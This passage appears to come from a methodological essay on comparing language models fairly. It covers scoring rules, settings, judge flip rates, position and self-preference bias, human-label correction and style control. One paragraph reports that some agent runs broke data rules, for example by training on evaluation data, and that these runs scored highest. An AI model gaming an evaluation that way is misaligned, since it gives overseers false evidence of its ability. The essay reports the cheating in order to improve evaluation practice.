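The original scoring rule for attack techniques searched everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, for the right identification codes and ignored wrong ones. The new metric grades only the techniques named in the submitted detection rule. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models gained 0.23 to 0.36 from the change. They return their reasoning in encrypted form, so the original scoring rule may have missed codes in it.

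For queries, the original rule required two different queries that returned data, while the new metric measures whether the agent tested the query it submitted. GPT-5.6 Terra met the original rule on 52% of tasks but tested its submitted query on every task.

The new metrics seem closer to what a security team would care about, but Garg and colleagues computed them from stored runs and had not committed to them beforehand. They also left the overall score unchanged. On each new metric, the best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other, so the reversal applies to the typical model in each group rather than the best.

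Faults in scoring do not always change the ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order (rank correlation 0.958).

When a model judges the answers, its instructions are part of the scoring rule. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models with five wordings of the same scoring instructions. Rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings on a question-answering task and in none on MT-Bench.

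Reporting only the best run can also reward cheating. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores. Evaluators can remove such runs by checking compliance before they compare scores.

### Identical settings or each model's best

Giving both models identical settings can still put one at a disadvantage. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming. With R2E-Gym and each model at its developer's recommended temperature, it beat Qwen3-32B 34.4% to 23.9%. With both models at temperature 0, it lost 19.2% to 22.3%. Each result is correct for its own conditions, but someone who would use the recommended settings needs the first one.

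The choice of settings determines what a win can show:

| How the tester runs the models | What a win for A supports |
|---|---|
| Same settings and agent software | A is better under those conditions |
| Same conditions, repeated with several agent programs | A is better across a range of conditions |
| Settings tuned for each model with equal effort | A's best known set-up beats B's |
| Each developer's own product as sold | Product A is better at the time of the test |

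Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. The tester should tune on separate prompts, because picking the setting with the highest test score inflates the result. If five settings are equally good and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the inflation is about 1.7 points. If the tester tunes only one model this way, only that model's score is inflated.

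A developer's own agent program can raise or lower its model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard agent program and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' own programs with a shared one on 570 cases and found that DeepSeek's model gained 4.4 points, GLM lost 6.8, and the results for Claude, GPT and Qwen were inconclusive.

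Models with the same limit on tokens or attempts can cost very different amounts to run. In Garg and colleagues' tests, a full run cost $2 with GLM-5.3-flash and $50 with Claude Opus 5. A buyer with a fixed budget may reasonably give the cheaper model more attempts, if they can pick the best one without seeing the final score. In the flight-delay task, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules, as judged on a separate set of flights, raised the median AUC by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. If the cheaper model wins with extra attempts, the result supports a claim that it is better value for money, not that it is more capable.

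## Measuring and correcting the judges

After both models have answered, the result depends on the judge. A judge can contradict itself, favor an answer because of its position, disagree with other judges, or make mistakes that help one model. Each fault needs its own check, because a judge can pass one check and fail another.

| Fault | Check | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | Show the identical pair again in the same order | Flip rate |
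| Favors a position | Show the pair again with the answers swapped | Share of pairs on which the winner changes |
| Disagrees with other judges | Give the same pairs to judges from other model families | Win rate for each judge separately |
| Errs in one model's favor | Have people label a random sample of the pairs | Error rate when A is better, and when B is |

### Repeating the same comparison

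Testers often fix a judge's version, set its temperature to 0 and assume that its verdicts are then repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this assumption with four judges, ten candidate models and ten re-runs. The judges compared each candidate's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). The answers stayed the same in every run, so any change in a verdict came from the judge. The table gives the flip rate, which is the chance that two runs disagree about the same pair of answers.

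| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of pairs. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard pairs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

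Over hundreds of prompts, most of this noise averaged out. Gemini's rankings had the same top model, top three and top five in every run, and no candidate moved from beating the GPT-4 baseline to losing to it. The noisier judges were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, because several candidates were nearly tied.

Ayyagari then checked which neighboring models in Gemini's ranking the data could separate. Of the nine pairs, six were statistically unresolved on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. Averaging the ten runs to remove the judge's randomness didn't change either count, so the main cause was the limited number of prompts.

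These flip rates are probably too low. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, which may have returned some stored verdicts instead of computing new ones. That could also explain part of Haiku's near-perfect score.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found more flipping under harsher conditions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1, and the average flip rate was 13.6%. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

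Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that disagree with the judge's own majority verdict, while Ayyagari defines it as the chance that two runs disagree. If a judge picks A in 40 runs and B in 10, the flip rate is 20% by Yagubyan's definition and about 32% by Ayyagari's. Ignoring ties, Yagubyan's average flip rate would be between 14% and 24% by Ayyagari's definition.

In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single run. But repeating runs only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. With a flip rate of 5%, like Gemini's, taking a majority would change at most about 5% of single verdicts, so it could not correct most of the errors of a judge that is wrong on 20% of pairs.

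### Swapping the order

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open-weight models compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner after the answers swapped places.

Random inconsistency alone can't make a judge change its winner on more than 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, whatever the order, the chance that its two verdicts differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its winner on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below the limit, so their swaps alone don't show whether the cause is position or noise. Repeating some pairs in the original order would help, because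 position bias makes verdicts change more often after a swap than on a repeat.

Judges vary widely in how they respond when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Some judges favor the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed after a swap in 908 comparisons of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one.

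Haiku was also the steadiest of Ayyagari's four judges, so a very low flip rate does not rule out position bias. Ayyagari's main experiment could not have detected this bias because it always showed the baseline's answer first. A pilot with 80 prompts swapped the order, and the same model won in both orders, but the two models clearly differed in quality.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 72% of questions, but the study's design doesn't establish this. Answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the judge may have preferred its own answers. The paper also describes the order as randomized, in which case A's wins would not show a position effect.

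Randomizing the order, or judging every pair in both orders, keeps position bias from favoring either model but doesn't recover the information lost when the judge follows position. If a judge follows position on 40% of pairs and is right on the rest, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%, because each model wins half of that 40%. Testers who judge both orders can treat pairs as ties when the verdict changes with the order and exclude them from the win rate, but the result then describes only the pairs on which the judge was consistent. Reporting the share of pairs whose verdict changed lets readers see how much information was lost.

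### Adding judges from other families

Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that most people would expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run by every judge that evaluated them.

Of the seven orderings that failed, three did so because the judges disagreed about the winner, and two because one judge gave different verdicts between runs. In the other two, every judge contradicted the expected ordering, though one of those results depended on the length of the answers. The criterion is strict, since one contrary run is enough to fail an ordering. When each judge's majority verdict across its runs is used instead, 10 of the 15 orderings held. Ayyagari chose the orderings, so these figures don't estimate how many published comparisons would fail.

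One of the three disagreements was about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself higher, and all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Favoritism could explain this, but so could the output limit, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers.

Combining judges by majority vote helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. The design-effect formula for related prompts also applies here, and it makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

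The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although a tester wouldn't know beforehand which judge would be best. A second judge from another family is therefore most useful as a check. If two judges give different win rates, the report should show both, because a combined figure would hide the disagreement.

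### Consistency is a poor measure of quality

A judge that always picked the longer answer would never flip and would pass every swap test. It would still be a bad judge.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that, conversely, an inconsistent judge can produce a good ranking. When two texts are almost equally good, either verdict is reasonable, and mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out. Mistakes on pairs that differ greatly in quality do more damage because they place a text far from its proper rank. Close pairs produce most of the inconsistency, yet an overall consistency score counts both kinds of pair equally.

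One study tested six small judges on two collections of 200 texts, school reading passages and student essays, that people had already rated. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict only 22% of the time when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across all 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the most widely separated pairs predicted ranking accuracy well (correlation 0.90). Overall consistency was a weaker predictor, and its correlation of 0.56 was not statistically significant.

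Twelve data points from six judges are too few to conclude that overall consistency is uninformative. The argument is also about ranking many texts of widely varying quality. A comparison between two strong models may consist mostly of close pairs, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more there. They advise choosing a judge by comparing its results with human ones, and treating inconsistency on obvious pairs as the more serious warning. That advice still applies.

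### Human judges

People also contradict themselves and one another, so testers should check them in the same ways. The most common check is to give the same pairs to two people independently. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers with graduate training in language processing label 400 pairs as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Under rules set in advance, they dropped one researcher whose labels barely matched the others' and came without notes. The other two gave the same label on 66.5% of pairs.

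The raters agreed 66.5% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, given how often each rater gave each verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (66.5 − 35)/(100 − 35), or 0.48. For comparison with the 66.5%, Yagubyan cites agreement rates of 81% among people judging MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena.

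Low agreement between raters can mean that they were careless, that the question was vague, or that people want different things from an answer. Better raters or clearer instructions can fix the first two problems. If tastes differ, there is no single correct verdict, and the win rate describes the preferences of the particular group who judged.

Expertise matters most when an answer can contain errors that a casual reader would miss, as happened with ChatGPT's imitators and with machine translation. If ordinary customers will use the model and the question is which answers they like, they are the right judges.

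Disagreement between people also limits what we can expect of a model judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model judge matched human preferences on 68% of comparisons, about as often as two people agree on Chatbot Arena. Two judges who were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently would also agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²).

### How random errors produce parity

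Suppose that model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and that the judge is right 80% of the time whichever model is better. A then receives 80% of the verdicts on the prompts it should win and 20% on those it should lose:

observed win rate = 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56%

The judge's mistakes have reduced A's margin from 10 points to 6. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the test needs (10/6)², or about 2.8, times as many. For 90% power, that is 730 decisive votes instead of 263. A tester who planned for 263 would have a much higher chance than the intended 10% of finding no significant difference.

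The problem is worse in an equivalence test, because a larger sample can make the tester more confident of a false claim. This judge shrinks every lead to 60% of its true size, so with an equivalence margin of 5 points, any true win rate up to about 58% will appear to lie within the margin. Any claim of equivalence therefore has to account for the judge's accuracy.

### Errors that favor one model

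When a judge's mistakes favor one side, they can create a lead, hide one or reverse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula:

observed win rate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *w* is A's true win rate, *a* is how often the judge is right when A is better, and *b* is how often it is right when B is better. The table compares a judge that is right 80% of the time whichever model is better with one that is biased towards A. The biased judge is right 90% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better.

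| A's true win rate | Observed with the even judge | Observed with the leaning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 56% | 66% |

With the leaning judge, a model that loses two prompts out of three appears level, and one that wins 40% of prompts appears to be ahead.

Model judges often favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. A judge's high ranking of its own answer doesn't prove bias, because that answer may be the best. The researchers compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave it. The places below are calculated from their published averages.

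| Model | Average place given by itself | Average place given by the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

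All eight models favored themselves, by 1.22 places on average. Moving up one place means beating one more of seven competitors, so judging itself raises a model's win rate by about 17 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the increase is 42 points.

The differences don't show which judge is the most biased. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Claude Opus 5 could hardly have raised its own answers by more than one place. The other judges are also models with their own biases. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blind review by physicians, so their results show that each judge differs from the rest, but not which is right.

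Judges still favor their own answers when the models' names are hidden. When the researchers labeled the answers to 200 of the questions with the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or choice of evidence. Removing the scoring criteria did not help either.

A judge's preference for its own answers can extend to answers from other models in the same family. In Awuni and colleagues' study, no judge saw its own answers, but judges from all four families gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of extra support to answers from their own family, with an average of 6.7.

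Their study also shows how easily a tester can miss this. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which looks neutral, but the other three judges gave the same answers only 42.1%. The Yi judge's scores therefore hid a clear deficit. Qwen's judge looked heavily biased because it gave its own family 62.0%, but the other judges also favored Qwen, with 54.4% support, because its answers were better. Both judges gave their own family about 7.6 points more support than the other judges did.

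Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof, since some other factor could lead a judge to find a text both more predictable and better.

Not every judge has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost none in two older Claude models, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The safest choice is a judge from a family that has no model in the comparison. Measuring the bias directly requires an outside standard of quality, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgments of the same answers.

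### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If people label a random sample of the pairs, the tester can estimate how far the judge's win rate is from theirs and correct for it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The simplest version is:

corrected win rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the labeled pairs − people's rate on the labeled pairs)

Suppose a judge picks model A in 50% of 1,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs from the same source, people pick A in 42% and the judge picks A in 50%. The judge's win rate for A is 8 points too high on those 100 pairs, so the corrected win rate is 50 − 8 = 42%.

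The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree on individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 24 of the 100. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula that we can write as:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*e* − (*p* − *h*)²)/*m*

In this formula, *p* is the win rate according to the judge, *h* is the win rate according to people, *e* is the share of pairs on which they disagree, *n* is the number of pairs with only a judge's verdict, and *m* is the number of labeled pairs. Here the variance is 0.25/1,000 + (0.24 − 0.0064)/100 = 0.0026. The standard error is 5.1 points, and the 95% interval is 42% ± 10 points.

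The 100 human labels alone also give 42%, ±9.7 points, so the 1,000 model verdicts added no precision. Without the correction, the verdicts would have been misleading, because 50% from 1,000 verdicts has a 90% interval of about ±2.6 points. A tester who trusted the judge could have declared the models equal to within 3 points, even though the human labels are compatible with B winning two prompts out of three.

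The simple version gives the judge full weight even when it is unreliable. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight from the labeled data:

corrected win rate = people's rate on the labeled pairs + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labeled pairs)

In the example the best weight is about 0.47. The estimate stays at 42% and the interval narrows to about ±8.4 points. Arawjo gives a formula for what this is worth in human labels:

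effective labels = *m*/(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

*N* is the total number of pairs, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's. In the example, *ρ*² is 0.28, so the 100 labels are worth about 134. An unlimited number of model verdicts would raise that only to 138. If the judge had disagreed with people on 10% of the pairs instead of 24%, the 100 labels would have been worth about 250.

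Better judges help, but correction can reduce the need for human labels only so far. Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no correction method can cut the human labels needed by more than half. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that testers can't phase people out either. If the share of comparisons judged by people shrinks towards zero, the accuracy of the estimated win rate stops improving at the usual rate, because human preferences vary in ways that a fixed judge can't reproduce.

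A correction measured on one model's answers also may not apply to another's. Fiedler tested this with model judges that marked answers to exam questions right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge did barely better than guessing when marking answers from Gemma 3 12B, but considerably better when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one shared correction for both models produced a confident result with the wrong model ahead. For a head-to-head test, testers should therefore label pairs from the two models being compared instead of reusing error rates from an earlier comparison.

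### High agreement does not remove the need for correction

Arawjo's simulations show that ordinary significance tests on a model judge's verdicts can find differences that don't exist, even when the judge agrees well with people. Researchers often report high agreement and then run these tests. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one side becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives about 37% of the time.

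Arawjo's example with real data uses 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then averaged the scores of six model judges from different providers. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, their agreement with the raters was 0.66, or "substantial". But the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored essays on one topic too high.

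After correction with the 120 human scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples, and the corrected test gave a false positive in 5% of them, which is the expected rate.

Arawjo recommends the following procedure:

1. Write and adjust the judge's instructions using separate data. Adjusting them on the labeled pairs makes the judge look more accurate than it is.
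2. Choose the pairs for human labeling at random. Aim for at least 30 per condition, and don't apply the correction with fewer than 15.
3. Calculate *ρ*² on the labeled pairs. At 0.4, the judge makes each human label worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, discard the judge's verdicts and analyze the human labels alone.
4. Apply the correction however high the agreement is.

The minimum of 30 labels is enough for the correction to work properly, but not to distinguish two similar models. With the judge from the example above, detecting a true win rate of 42% with 80% power would take about 240 human labels and 1,000 model verdicts. Without the judge, it would take 307 human labels.

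If the judge agrees with people on every pair in a small labeled sample, the correction treats the judge as flawless. With 30 pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary pairs to the labeled set for each condition, with one mistake in each direction, so that the interval reflects some doubt about the judge.

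## Separating style from substance

Style can sway even a careful, consistent judge, so a tester who wants to know which model gives better information has to separate the effect of style from that of content.

### How style wins votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a blind arena in which users compare two answers during an ordinary conversation. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other answer, and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also favored answers with richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

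Tone also matters. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a model classified the tone of each chatbot's answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

These are correlations, and a cheerful model may also be a better one. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly and a direct version of a chatbot. The friendly version averaged 6.16 for helpfulness and the direct version 5.98, which is not a significant difference. But each participant used only one version, while arena voters see two responses side by side.

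Attractive writing can make a weaker model look equal to a stronger one, as it did for ChatGPT's imitators. It probably also helped an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reach second place on LMArena. Users noticed that the public version didn't give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When LMArena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting, the experimental version dropped in the ranking.

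A model can rank lower because its answers have little formatting. In Scale AI's comparison of 13 models, OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, the markup that chat programs display as headings, lists and bold text. It ranked ninth, but fifth after Scale AI adjusted for Markdown alone.

### When style reveals the author

A judge who recognizes a model's writing can identify the model even when its name is removed. A regular user of one chatbot may know its usual headings or how it opens an answer, and vote for the company they already like. Scale AI's design increases this risk because one of the two answers always comes from the model the user was just talking to. Scale AI's ratings include a term to correct for that.

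Arena found a related effect in the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model had an advantage if it came from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns, and the ratings have corrected for this since May 2026. This may be because users recognize the model, or because it continues the conversation more smoothly. Arena discards votes from conversations in which the user tries to make a model identify itself, but no filter can detect a user who recognizes a model and doesn't say so.

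Style also seems to be part of why model judges favor their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting the answers in another style reduced this preference but didn't eliminate it, so content may play a part too.

Testers can check the blinding by asking judges, after each vote, to guess which model wrote which answer. With 80 pairs, 50 or more correct guesses would be significantly better than chance. A high score may mean that judges recognized the models by their style, but judges can also guess correctly by crediting the better answer to the more famous model.

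### The style-control model

Style control adds the differences in style to the model that produces Bradley-Terry ratings:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = (rating of A − rating of B) + *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + …

*P* is the chance that A's answer wins, and the left side is its log-odds. Each *d* is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, such as length, and each *c* is a coefficient for how strongly that feature predicts votes. The ratings here are in log-odds, and multiplying them by about 174 converts them to the Elo-like scale that leaderboards use.

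A program fits the ratings and coefficients to all the votes at once. Because every model has its own rating, the length coefficient depends mainly on whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its rival's. The adjusted ratings predict which model would win if the two answers were equal on every listed feature. The answers can still differ in accuracy, completeness and any other unlisted feature.

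In the running example, A wins 43 of 80 prompts, or 53.8%. Suppose A's answers are on average 1.2 standard deviations longer, and the length coefficient estimated from a large arena's votes is 0.25 per standard deviation.

1. A's observed log-odds are log(43/37) = 0.15.
2. Length contributes about 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30.
3. The adjusted log-odds are 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, which is a win rate of 46.3%.

The adjustment turns a 43–37 lead into a 37–43 deficit. With only 80 votes, the adjusted interval is still about 36% to 57%, even if the coefficient is exactly right.

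Estimating the coefficient from the same 80 votes would make the adjusted win rate much less precise. If the length difference varies from prompt to prompt by one standard deviation, the adjusted interval widens to about 30% to 63%, and matching the precision of the raw win rate takes about 2.4 times as many votes. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the data could not separate the effect of A's length from the effect of its quality.

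### From AlpacaEval to the arenas

Dubois and colleagues introduced this kind of regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) to correct for model judges' preference for long answers. In August of that year, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the idea to the arena's human votes, using length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists as features. It divided the difference in each feature by the total for both answers, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

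Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, meaning that a one-standard-deviation increase in length would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. The other three features had coefficients of 0.031 or less. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

A style feature with a small coefficient can still change the ranking a lot if models differ widely in how much they use it. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it by eight.

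Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Since August 2025, the search ranking has shown ratings without style control by default, because Arena found that style affects votes differently in search. This exception implies that style-controlled ratings were the default on comparable rankings.

### The French Compar:IA study

The most detailed recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations from Compar:IA, a blind arena run by the French government. It ranks 116 models and measures only the text visible when the user voted. It adjusts first for formatting alone, then for formatting, length and language together. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each one-standard-deviation difference in a feature.

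| Feature | Formatting model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | Not included | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | Not included | +16.8% |

Raising the odds of winning by 19% would turn an even contest into a 54% win rate, and raising them by 11% would turn it into 53%. The apparent effect of bold text shrinks by almost half in the joint model because answers with more bold text also tend to be longer. The separate figures for length, lists and headings are therefore unreliable. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable predictors.

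In the joint model, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one turn, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Users chose whether to continue, so this difference doesn't show that longer conversations make people ignore formatting.

The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. However, adjusting for formatting reversed the expected winner in only 5.3% of the recorded comparisons. Such reversals are most likely between closely matched models, which are also the models that parity claims are usually about.

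Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted ranking agreed better than the original with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The broadest comparison was with Epoch AI's combined index, which covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the arena was 0.717 before adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the joint adjustment.

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks in the analysis, but none of the changes was significant. For the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a small improvement can't be ruled out. The index also didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that style control moved furthest on Compar:IA's live leaderboard.

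### Clinicians' votes

Expert judges also respond to formatting. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who typed their own medical questions and compared answers from two unnamed models. Bold text significantly raised an answer's chance of winning, and lists significantly lowered it. Preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804), but length was not a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for the models and the other style features.

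That result is weaker evidence against a length effect than it appears. The length coefficient was 0.118, and its interval of −0.073 to 0.322 includes both zero and the 0.249 that LMSYS found among the general public.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their ranking is stable because the ratings before and after style control correlate at 0.96. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to second or third; the paper's text and supplementary table give different ranks. The leading models' intervals overlap heavily with or without style control, so the votes don't establish which of them is best.

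Clinicians gave written reasons for about a tenth of their votes. They mentioned depth and detail in about a third of these reasons and accuracy in about a fifth. This suggests that they preferred longer answers partly for what the extra text contained.

### Does adjustment remove bias or quality?

Supporters of style control argue that it makes a ranking better reflect what the models can do. When voters pick an answer for its bold headings, their votes are weak evidence that the answer is right, and a leaderboard that counts such votes encourages developers to train models to win them.

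The main objection to adjusting for length is that good answers often need more words. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that the quality of legal work often depends on edge cases and attention to detail, which take space. If A's answers are longer because they cover exceptions that B leaves out, the adjusted win rate describes an impossible comparison, in which A's answers are as short as B's but still cover those exceptions.

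This choice can greatly affect a model's rank. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering dropped from second place to seventh. The adjustment is fair if people simply trust slow answers more, but it underrates the model if the extra reasoning produces better answers.

Collecting more votes can't settle this, because both explanations predict that longer, better-formatted or slower answers will win. Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments that vary the presentation but keep the content the same.

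### Rewriting the same content

In an experiment of this kind, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Each result was then rewritten without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair had been through the same process. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair.

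People chose the flattering version about half the time, while model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, differed from people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists. Since the models strongly preferred lists, people probably did too, which would mean that people can choose a response for its list format even when the other response has nearly the same content. That is a reason to adjust for lists, at least when the comparison is meant to measure content.

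Rewriting can accidentally change the content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrations, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds that sessions should last at least 30 minutes. A judge may prefer that version for the added fact rather than the length.

Experiments can also show that style is not the cause. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), two Gemma judges scored the same texts differently, and the size of the gap correlated most strongly with length and style. The researchers then edited 24 of the texts with the most unusual gaps. Cutting their length by about 30% while keeping the technical claims left the gap almost unchanged, and so did removing hedging and emphasis. The sample was small and the study was about differences between judges, but the result suggests that correcting for length would not have addressed the cause of the gap.

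A tester can apply the method to a head-to-head test by having a third model rewrite both answers to the same length and layout, then collecting a second set of votes. Comparing the two win rates shows how much the original presentation mattered. The rewriting also makes it harder to recognize which model wrote each answer. A person should check a sample of the rewrites for added or lost facts, and the rewriting model should not also judge the results.

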